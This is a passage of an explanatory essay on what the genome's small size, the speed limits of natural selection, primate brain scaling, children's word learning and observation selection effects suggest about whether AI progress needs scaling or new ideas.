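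Legg also describes one small, fixed predictor that can learn any sequence a computer can generate reasonably quickly, meaning that the nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. The sequences that require a complex predictor are so slow to compute that nobody would meet them in practice. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a brain, or an AI for use in the real world, needs a long description.

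The small predictor is useless in practice, though. After reading n digits, it tries every program of up to n bits and runs each for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. By the hundredth digit, that can take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. AIXI, though elegant, is impractical for a similar reason. A learner with limited time and data probably needs built-in shortcuts, and Legg's theorem does not show how long their description would be. Legg acknowledges that analysing how quickly predictors learn would be much harder.

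In any consistent system of mathematics, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can prove that a given predictor learns everything up to that level, even when it does. Legg estimates this level at around 1,000 bits, and concludes that work on very general prediction must at some point become mainly experimental. But engineers seldom need such a proof, because they can test a system on the problems they care about, which is how they developed language models.

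### How fast selection can write information

The size of the genome is one limit on the brain's design. The speed of evolution might be another, because natural selection adds information only when some individuals leave more descendants than others.

Suppose each pair of parents has four children and two survive to reproduce. Selection has picked half of the children, which provides one bit of information. If each pair has 16 children and two survive, selection has picked one in eight, which provides three bits. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, traces this reasoning to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. In 1961 Kimura put the maximum at one bit per generation for a population that doubles before selection halves it again.

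Worden extended the limit to sexual reproduction in 1995. He measures the information visible in a species' bodies and behaviour. If half of a population has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all their descendants blue-eyed, the species has gained one bit. By his calculation, a species with N offspring per pair can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. This limit covers the whole organism, including the brain and the immune system.

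If the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six million years ago and a generation takes 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations since. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes (kB), about the size of a 5,000-word plain text file. That is less than a five-hundredth of Nielsen's figure of 16 MB for what makes the human brain different.

Worden applies the same reasoning to the whole history of brains. He estimates that there have been 100 million generations in half a billion years and assumes, for illustration, that each added a tenth of a bit of information to the brain's design. The total, 10 million bits or 1.25 MB, is an approximate upper limit on the information in the design of any animal's brain. This can be much smaller than the amount of DNA under selection because, as Worden points out, the genome encodes a body very inefficiently.

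The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999 and repeated it in a textbook in 2003. As Worden describes MacKay's model, each individual has a genome of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. In each generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex and up to about √G bits with it.

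The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. If G is 100 million and the bits start out at random, individuals have about 50 million good bits each, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Removing the worse half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 good bits. The survivors then mix their genes, and their children vary by a similar amount, so selection can repeat the gain. Sex lets good changes from different individuals end up in the same descendant instead of having to compete.

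For a genome of this size, √G is 10,000, so 240,000 generations at 10,000 bits per generation would allow 2.4 billion bits, or 300 MB. That is 24 times what the model's genome can hold. In MacKay's model, the time since the split from chimpanzees therefore hardly limits the design, and the only limit left is the size of the genome.

Worden calls it absurd to assume, as MacKay does, that fitness is a sum of contributions from each correct letter. He argues that a protein doesn't work a little better with each correct letter, and that an eye or a brain works only if many parts fit together. Fitness should therefore be more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. He also gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages of four bits. Each stage gives a 2% advantage and takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population,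 which is about 0.03 bits per generation.

The example is a weaker objection than it looks, because it follows only one organ. In a sexual population, a hundred unrelated improvements of this kind could spread at the same time, for a total of about 3 bits per generation, while typical individuals differed in fitness by only about 10%. Multiplying fitness advantages doesn't automatically bring back the old limit either, since multiplying many small advantages gives much the same result as adding them. Worden has a stronger point about changes that are useless unless several others are already in place. These are slow to evolve, and brains may depend on many of them.

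Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit. They compare what happens to a population under selection with what would happen by chance alone, and measure the difference in bits. For a sexual population, the gain per generation is at most

2 × N × C

N is the size of the population and C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce. Earlier limits were much stricter because they assumed strong selection. Selection can guarantee that a new mutation takes over in one generation only by preventing everyone without it from reproducing, which makes C extremely large. Weak selection only changes a mutation's odds of spreading, but it can act on thousands of places in the genome at once and gain up to N times as many bits for the same C.

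For humans, Hledík and colleagues take an effective population of 10,000 and a modest selection cost of 0.03, which gives 600 bits per generation. Over 240,000 generations, that would be 144 million bits, or 18 MB.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Total over 240,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's illustrative share for the brain | 0.1 | 3 kB |
| Kimura's limit for the whole body | 1 | 30 kB |
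| Hledík and colleagues' human example | 600 | 18 MB |
| MacKay's model with 100 million bits | Up to 10,000 | 12.5 MB, the whole genome in the model |

Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that human evolution came close to their limit, because some selection was probably strong and changes in the environment could have reversed earlier gains. The true figure may be anywhere from a few kilobytes to several megabytes. That range is too wide to support a claim that human and chimpanzee brains differ only slightly, and its upper end is no lower than the estimates from comparing DNA.

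Selection must also protect old information from new mutations. Yudkowsky once calculated from this that the human genome could hold at most 25 MB of meaningful information. A computer simulation contradicted his calculation, but *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* points out that this doesn't mean the genome actually holds more. Hledík and colleagues likewise find that mutation doesn't necessarily keep a sexual population's information below the size of its genome.

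Their work also makes 63 MB a less certain upper limit, because the rest of the genome could hold a lot of information in total even if selection at any one place is too weak to detect. The firm upper limit from the genome is therefore still the full 775 MB.

Worden's comparison of the human brain with other brains depends less on the disputed rate. If animals with brains have had 100 million generations, the 240,000 since the split from chimpanzees are about a quarter of 1% of the total. Unless selection added information to brains much faster in our lineage than in others, most of the brain's design must be older than humans. The formula of Hledík and colleagues implies that a small population, such as our ancestors', would normally gain information more slowly than a large one. Worden concludes that human brains mostly have more of the same neural circuits as other primates' brains, with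 very little new design.

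## Does the genome-size argument favour scaling or new ideas?

Worden concludes that the human brain is mostly a larger version of an older design. If that is right, supporters of scaling can cite the genome as evidence that evolution produced a species that does mathematics by enlarging a brain that already worked. People who think AI needs a new idea also start from the genome's small size. They argue that it has no room for anything like the weights of a trained model, so people must be born with an unusually good way of learning, which AI may not have yet.

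### The human brain as a large primate brain

The scaling side relies mainly on cell counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who dissolve brain tissue into a uniform liquid and count the cell nuclei in samples. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives totals of about 86 billion neurons for humans, 33 billion for gorillas and 28 billion for chimpanzees. In most other respects, our brain looks ordinary for a primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) reports that its mass is what one would predict from its number of neurons, and that its ratio of cortical neurons to other neurons is also as expected.

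The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because elephants have more than we do. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex has only about 5.6 billion, while the human cortex has about 17 billion, a fifth of our total. Supporters of scaling can reasonably argue that cortical neurons are the ones that matter, but this argument would be more convincing if they had made it before the elephant count was known.

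Geneticists have found some of the changes that may have produced the extra neurons. One is ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have. In the fetal brain, it increases the number of basal progenitors, dividing cells that later produce neurons. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes how marmosets, small monkeys with smooth brains, developed a larger, folded neocortex (the main part of the cortex) when researchers gave them the gene. Mice with the gene kept their larger neocortex into adulthood and showed better cognitive abilities, according to *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*.

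The NOTCH2NL genes have a similar effect. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that humans have three working versions, while other apes have only one, which doesn't work. Raising the genes' activity produces more progenitors. When researchers disabled two of them in human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, cells turned into neurons too early, leaving fewer cells to keep dividing.

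None of these genes has to contain a plan for a new kind of thinking. If every progenitor divided once more before producing neurons, the brain would have twice as many. Getting from 28 billion to 86 billion neurons takes only about 1.6 doublings. Real development is messier, but a very small genetic change could build a much bigger brain in this way. Adam Marblestone, formerly a neuroscience researcher at DeepMind, drew the parallel with AI in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He said the program for an eight-layer transformer is hardly different from the program for a three-layer one.

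The parallel is a problem for the scaling side because a threefold increase in brain size is tiny by AI standards. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, tripling a model's weights would remove only about 31% of the extra loss caused by its limited size. If tripling the brain took our ancestors from cracking nuts to discovering general relativity, then either brains gain far more from size than language models do, or something besides size changed.

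The growth of the human brain also depended on having a design that scaled well. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* explains that primates fit more neurons into the same volume than other mammals, so they can add neurons without needing an impossibly large head. That improvement came long before humans, and it made larger brains practical, much as the transformer did for larger language models. The step from apes to humans is therefore decent evidence that scaling can achieve a lot once the right design exists, but it doesn't show whether a transformer trained mostly on text is such a design.

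### Wiring, timing, language and culture

Some parts of the brain may have grown more than others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that put the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, at nearly 30% of the human neocortex but only 17% of the chimpanzee's. Researchers still argue about this. According to *A Brain for Speech*, recent evidence suggests that the prefrontal cortex grew together with other higher-order areas, while the areas for sensation and movement changed less. Even so, a change in proportions could take nearly as little genetic information to encode as a change in size.

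The brain's wiring and the timing of its development changed as well. *Possible roles of deep cortical neurons and oligodendrocytes* reports that the network connecting the cortex's interneurons to one another is ten times larger in humans than in mice, although humans have only three times as many interneurons. Because the comparison is with mice, we can't tell how much of this change happened after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Another human gene, SRGAP2C, increases the density of spines, the small bumps where neurons receive many of their connections, and delays the neocortex's maturation. A brain that matures slowly may stay easy to train for longer. The AI equivalent would be a change to the training method, which the strict definition of scaling excludes.

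Marblestone suggested to Patel that language might have required few genetic changes, perhaps only enough to connect hearing areas to memory areas and to some social instincts. But its effects would have been enormous, because it let people learn from one another. Patel gave an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, of a bean that is poisonous unless the cook follows a ten-step procedure exactly. A person is unlikely to discover all ten steps alone but can learn them from an elder. Once people could learn from others in this way, a larger cortex became more useful, since there was more to learn. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* similarly describes human brain evolution as a set of cycles that reinforced one another, some within an individual and others across generations.

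Culture could explain why a threefold increase in brain size had such large effects. A slightly better learner with access to what thousands of others have learned may end up knowing far more than a slightly worse learner without it. This possibility makes the human brain a weaker example of pure scaling, but it doesn't much weaken the case for scaling language models, which are trained on written culture from the start.

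### What Byrnes and Marblestone think the genome stores

In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that language models are missing an idea, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He reasons that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in a small genome, and that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans have used that algorithm to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

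Byrnes believes the core is in the cortex, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million units, with connections that start out more or less random. There are dozens of theories about how the cortex's layers work, but he thinks none of them can be both correct and complete, because anyone with such a theory could turn it into a program that sees, talks and founds companies.

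He also points to children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on text with no grammar would never do this. That is good evidence that people bring something important to language, but it doesn't show that what they bring is general or simple, because the children could have been using instincts specific to language.

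*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article by Marblestone in Asterisk, describes how Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It has almost no knowledge at birth and builds a model of the world from experience. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of fixed rules. It produces innate reactions and the rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

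Fixed rules can't refer to anything a person has yet to learn. Marblestone illustrated Byrnes's solution for Patel with the example of a spider. The steering subsystem has its own crude vision, and it makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. A circuit elsewhere, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Its inputs include concepts from the learning subsystem, and the ones that improve its predictions gain influence. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger the flinch, although the genome contains nothing about words.

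Marblestone suspects that the rewards are the main thing AI lacks. Developers tend to prefer mathematically simple training goals, such as predicting the next token, whereas evolution may have produced many goals for different brain areas and ages. Babies, for example, pay special attention to faces and voices, and young animals enjoy play long before the skills they practise are useful. Patel pointed out that these goals would take little space, since a reward rule can be a single line of code and a thousand of them would still be a short program. At 25 bytes a line, that program would be 25 kB.

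Some evidence supports this picture. Asterisk cites a 2023 mouse-brain study that found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This makes sense if the genome specifies steering in much more detail than the cortex, though these regions also control functions such as body temperature and hunger, which may need their own special cells. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came closer to the tutor's song, and these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone concedes that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from confirmed.

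The two men's views have different consequences for AI. If the brain's secret is one learning algorithm in the cortex, as Byrnes thinks, a single discovery could transform the field. If it is a long list of special-purpose rewards, progress would be more like steady refinement, and developers could skip many of the rewards, such as a beaver's interest in sticks, because an AI has no use for them.

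Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI from scratch will take about one gaming graphics card, and that the new kind of AI will need at most 30 person-years of further research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. In the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*, a critic objected that simple ideas can still take a long time to develop. The critic's example was the modern language model, much of which could be described in a 30-page guide but which took researchers many years to develop. Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small, useful steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many useful parts, and an incomplete copy should already be useful.

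One reply compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. The same person suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights, and that the rest of evolution only solved problems such as supplying a larger brain with blood. This is the scaling argument again, starting from rats instead of chimpanzees. Someone could therefore believe both that AI still lacks the fundamental insights and that scaling would be enough once someone found them.

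Byrnes gave the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote, as an example of a problem that might have a simple solution nobody had found. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof that Alpöge found with Claude. Even the shortened version runs to 76,000 lines, so it doesn't show that a simple solution existed. Claude's part in the proof also counts somewhat against Byrnes's prediction that language models would be no more than ordinary research tools in the search for the missing core.

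### How much data a child gets

The argument for a better learning algorithm depends on people needing much less data than AI does, which appears to be true for language. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes about 100 million words by age 13, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) allows up to a billion. Many current models train on one to ten trillion words, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026).

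If a child hears 100 million words and a model is trained on ten trillion, the model gets 100,000 times as many. With the figures most favourable to the model, a billion words for the child and one trillion for the model, it still gets 1,000 times as many.

Models and children don end up with different abilities. A model that has read ten trillion words knows more law, chemistry and Finnish than a typical 13-year-old. It is fairer to train a model on a child's data and see what it learns. *Baby Scale* (2026) did this with transcripts of videos from children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they gained less than models trained on artificial text. This may be partly because transcripts leave out what the child was looking at.

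Frank found that children also get better at learning as they get older. He compared vocabulary records for 1,841 children with language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. In his statistical model, the odds that a child can say a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If children only accumulated examples at a steady rate, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates for children were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. For the language models, κ stayed around 1.

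A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" after a few mentions at the zoo. Frank suggests two explanations: children's brains mature, and children use the language they already know to work out the rest. He relied on parents' reports of which words children could say, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from better speech rather than faster learning. The result still counts against attributing children's efficiency entirely to a head start from evolution, because a fixed head start would not obviously make each later example more useful.

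A child may receive more data than the model once vision is included. If we assume that the eyes send the brain one megabyte of data per second, a child who is awake for 14 hours a day receives about 240,000 gigabytes (GB) of visual data by age 13. The model's ten trillion words, at six bytes per word, come to 60,000 GB.

| What counts as the child's data | Child by age 13 | Model's text | Model's data relative to the child's |
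|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard | 0.6 GB | 60,000 GB | 100,000 times as much |
| Everything seen, at 1 MB per second | 240,000 GB | 60,000 GB | A quarter as much |
| One part in a thousand of what is seen | 240 GB | 60,000 GB | 250 times as much |

The last row matters because most of what the eyes send is redundant. A wall looks the same from one second to the next, whereas a page of text usually contains something new. Nobody knows how much to discount visual data for this redundancy, so the calculation can support almost any conclusion about total data. But vision can't fully explain people's efficiency, since children born blind also learn to talk and reason.

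Driving is a cleaner case because the human and the AI both see the road. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the reporter recalls needing 50 supervised hours for a Florida licence. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the real miles alone would take 6.7 million hours, about 130,000 times the learner's practice. But a teenager has already spent about 16 years seeing and moving before the first lesson. Marblestone also cautions in the article that people may be better only at learning things that matter in the human world, not at learning in general, so an AI that predicts how proteins fold might gain little from copying them.

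The genome's size also doesn't imply that all of this efficiency comes from a learning algorithm. A genome can't contain trained weights for a whole brain, but it can contain a useful starting point. Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed networks carried over visual features that sped up some later learning, and some of a child's advantage could come from a similar head start. The genome's size limits how detailed that head start can be, but we can't infer from it how much the head start helps.

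### Whether pretraining is more like evolution or childhood

If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the comparison with a child's 100 million words is unfair, because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the child's brain. Amodei takes roughly this view. He told Patel that language models start nearly blank, with random weights, while a human brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore places pretraining between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning.

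A model learns in context when it adapts to material in its prompt without changing its weights. Amodei places this kind of learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning, and he thinks models that can take in a million tokens are already very good at it. A million tokens is about 770,000 words, roughly what a child hears in one to eight months by Frank's figures.

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving AI, prefers not to compare AI with animals. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" by imitating what people have put on the internet (quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI). He also calls pretraining "crappy evolution". According to TeamDay's summary, *Andrej Karpathy*, evolution and pretraining both supply a starting point with some built-in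 abilities, but pretraining is the one that engineers can carry out.

Patel objected that evolution compresses everything it passes on into the genome, so it is more like finding an algorithm for learning during a lifetime than supplying knowledge. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy agreed that the compression is miraculous and that DNA must include learning algorithms. But he said the aim is to build useful things, not animals, and ghosts are what people know how to build.

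Patel's objection is a good one. The weights of a large model take up far more space than the genome, so pretraining can pass on millions of facts that evolution would have had to leave out. In AI, the learning algorithm that evolution discovered corresponds mostly to the training code, which researchers write themselves. Byrnes makes a related point in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). If someone built a language model that kept learning after deployment by updating its weights, that ability would come from the code that runs the updates, not from imitating people who learn.

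If Sutskever is right that programming is too recent for people to have evolved an aptitude for it, the idea that pretraining replaces evolution doesn't explain why models need so much data to learn to program. It is a better explanation if programming relies on abilities that evolved earlier, because pretraining then has to supply those abilities too.

Pretraining seems to do a little of what evolution did for people and a great deal of what schooling does, so the factor of 100,000 is a poor measure of how much worse AI's learning algorithm is than people's. Comparing how quickly people and trained models learn something new to both would be more informative.

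### Whether compute can replace data efficiency

A superintelligence may not need to learn as efficiently as a child, because developers can train it once and copy it, whereas each person has to learn to read separately. If a model needed 100,000 times as much data as a person gets in a lifetime but then ran as a million copies, each copy would account for only a tenth of a lifetime's data. Patel similarly told Marblestone that it makes sense to build more knowledge into a mind that can be copied.

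Compute can also make up for a poor algorithm. The critic who answered Byrnes on the Alignment Forum expects the first systems of a new kind to need perhaps 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. That much computation is impractical on a gaming card but feasible in the data centres that companies have built for language models. The mathematical results of 2026 are further evidence that inefficient learners can do outstanding work. Claude needed to read trillions of words to prove theorems, far more than any mathematician needs, but people still accept its proofs.

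This works as long as developers can collect or generate more data. For example, they can have a model attempt a million proofs and check each one by computer. But they can't get data on a million patients with a disease that has affected only 200 people, or decades of records from a company founded last year. A superintelligence would have to handle many cases like these. Even if its training used data inefficiently, it would afterwards need to learn from a small number of examples about as well as people do. Scaling and refinement may be enough if in-context learning can provide this ability. Otherwise, the new-ideas side is right about what is missing, though the solution may not resemble a cortex.

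There is some reason to expect progress from better methods. In the BabyLM challenge, research teams compete to train models on about as many words as a child encounters, and *Once Upon a Time* reports that the most promising improvements have come from changes to the architecture and the training objective. Hassabis, quoted by Transformer, puts the chance that AGI still needs "one or two big ideas" at roughly 50%.

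Even if superintelligence needs a new idea, the wait may not be long. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the wait for the next event will probably be about as long as the time since the last one. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for an equally large advance would be nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. This estimate is very crude because it relies on a single interval, but the essay adds that the next idea would probably spread faster than the transformer did, because the computers needed to scale it up already exist.

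## What follows from the fact that blind evolution produced intelligence

If AI still lacks an essential idea, it is one that evolution found without any understanding. Many writers have concluded that engineers, who can plan, should also be able to produce intelligence, and much faster.

The roboticist Hans Moravec has made this argument since the 1970s. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote him in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* as writing that the intelligence of evolved animals should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order." He compared this with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers reduces the argument to two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without a miracle, and that if evolution can do that, people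 can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers leaves open whether people would design an intelligent machine themselves or run a sped-up version of evolution on a computer and let it find the design. Shulman and Bostrom treat the two routes as separate arguments because they need different premises.

### The argument from problem difficulty

On the version in which people do the designing, evolution's success shows that the problem can't be extremely hard:

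1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom grant that evolution produced us and that engineers will probably solve any such problem that isn't extremely difficult, but they are less sure that engineers can match evolution. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, because people can use theory and foresight where evolution can only try nearby changes. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, none of which evolution produced in any animal. But evolution had far more time and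 far more trials, and engineers still can't match some of its results, such as a bacterium's ability to build a copy of itself from simple chemicals in under an hour.

Confidence in engineers therefore has to come from their own record. That record was thin in 2012, but the mathematics of 2026 makes it much stronger. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, however, someone confident enough in engineers doesn't need evolution as evidence, because good enough engineers could also solve problems too hard for evolution.

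The argument also applies only up to the human level, since evolution has never produced a superintelligence. It doesn't show which method would work, so someone who believes in scaling and someone who thinks a new idea is needed can both accept all four premises.

### What our own existence can tell us

The premise that intelligence is not hard for evolution looks safe, because evolution did it. The trouble is that nobody could ever have observed anything else. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we could tell two possibilities apart:

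- **Non-hard intelligence:** Small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence.
- **Hard intelligence:** Workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever gets there.

Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, every civilisation that evolves will look back and find that evolution produced it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds with observers in them can be observed. Shulman contrasts intelligence with biological sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it in bats, so finding it there is evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. We would find intelligence in our own ancestors however hard it was to evolve.

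Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and the two leading rules give very different answers. Suppose the universe has exactly 1,000 planets with life. If intelligence evolves easily, 900 of them produce a civilisation, and if it is hard to evolve, one does. Each civilisation has the same number of people. Before taking our own existence into account, we consider the two hypotheses equally likely.

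Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all members of civilisations. On either hypothesis, everyone in that group will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet. Our existence therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis, and the odds stay at 50:50.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that our existence is a reason to favour hypotheses that predict more observers. We multiply each hypothesis's probability by the number of civilisations it predicts. This gives odds of 900 to 1 that intelligence is easy to evolve, which raises the probability from 50% to 99.9%.

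To make SIA more intuitive, Shulman imagines a radio host who tosses a coin. On heads, the host phones one number picked at random from the directory, and on tails, the host phones 100. Anyone who gets a call should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. SIA treats existing as something like getting the call. A critic can answer that everyone in the directory already exists, and that there is no comparable group of people waiting to find out whether they will exist.

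SIA also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, someone who accepts SIA could have evidence that makes intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely to be hard to evolve as not, and should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not hard. SIA also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, if we initially give that any positive probability.

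Even SIA does not favour the hypotheses on which intelligence evolves most easily. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilisations would take 4.5 billion years to appear, as ours did. If civilisations were common, another might have colonised the Earth before people evolved, unless something usually keeps civilisations from spreading. These observations suggest that intelligence evolves fairly reliably but slowly.

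SSA helps sceptics less than it seems to, because if intelligence rarely evolves, only an enormous universe is likely to contain any. If the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ per planet with life, and there were far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets, there would probably be no civilisations at all, so our existence would be strong evidence against those odds. This doesn't settle the matter, because some cosmological theories make the universe infinite. But the smaller the universe is, the less we need to worry that intelligence took extreme luck.

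### Crows, octopuses and a shared ancestor

Anyone who prefers SSA can still learn from features of Earth that a civilisation would not necessarily find on its own planet. Suppose we thought it equally likely that biological sonar exists on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth would then make the higher figure a hundred times as likely as the lower one. The same reasoning applies to clever animals that aren't our ancestors.

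The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, and they can remember, signal visually and use tools. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

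Evolution went from simple nervous systems to memory, learning and tool use several times, which is hard to explain by luck that only our ancestors had.

But the animals may have shared some luck. As far as we know, nervous systems of the relevant kind evolved only once, and all these animals inherited them. A shared inheritance can make traits look more independent than they are. Octopuses, flies and people have very different eyes, for example, but all use opsins, proteins that their common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of that wormlike ancestor may likewise have made large, flexible brains possible later.

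The animals may also have a kind of intelligence that doesn't scale. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are little use for anything else. Only humans have built a civilisation, so the step from a crow's intelligence to a physicist's could be extremely hard. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to make the step may prevent others from following. Humans now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user and have driven many species to extinction. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, add that nobody has found a single mental ability that is entirely missing from other animals and would explain human technology.

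In Shulman's view, the animals leave three main possibilities:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a simple nervous system.
- There is a hard step between animals such as crows or chimpanzees and people.
- The common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

The lucky brain design most closely matches the view that AI needs one more idea and then scaling, though the design would have appeared in our ancestors half a billion years ago.

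### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a gloomier conclusion in 1983 from when humans appeared. Nobody knows how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a civilisation on a planet like ours if it had unlimited time. If the average were far shorter than the planet's habitable lifetime, we would expect to find ourselves on a young Earth, but we appeared after about 4.5 billion years. If the average were about as long as the habitable lifetime, a biological timescale would match an astronomical one by coincidence, which Carter thought unlikely. He preferred the remaining possibility, that the average is far longer. In that case, most such planets become uninhabitable before a civilisation evolves, and on the few where one does evolve, it tends to appear late.

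Carter explained the long average time by "hard steps", changes that intelligent life requires but that would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. His first suggestions were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

The timing puts a limit on how many hard steps there can have been. If a planet has twice as long, each step has about twice the chance of happening, so two steps in a row are four times as likely and n steps are 2ⁿ times as likely. Among planets that eventually succeed, the share that do so within a fraction f of the habitable period is therefore fⁿ. Current estimates give the Earth a little over a billion more habitable years, so people appeared about four-fifths of the way through:

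| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as ours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven hard steps. Carter originally allowed only one or two, because he assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, which meant that humans had appeared only halfway through the habitable period. Later estimates of a shorter period allowed for more steps, and he raised his number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

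The calculation can't show how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, illustrates this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about successful attempts. In one such attempt, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easiest locks took noticeably less time than the others, but the three hardest took similar times. Even a lock that averaged a million years would take about as long as those three in a successful attempt, because any attempt in which one of these locks took its average time would fail.

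The timing of evolution rules out hundreds of hard steps on the way to human brains, but it can't rule out a single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. For AI, it matters most when the steps happened, because engineers don't need to reproduce the origin of life or of multicellular bodies. Hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history, so it's very unlikely that several came close together at the end. If there were five and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, the chance that another fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%.

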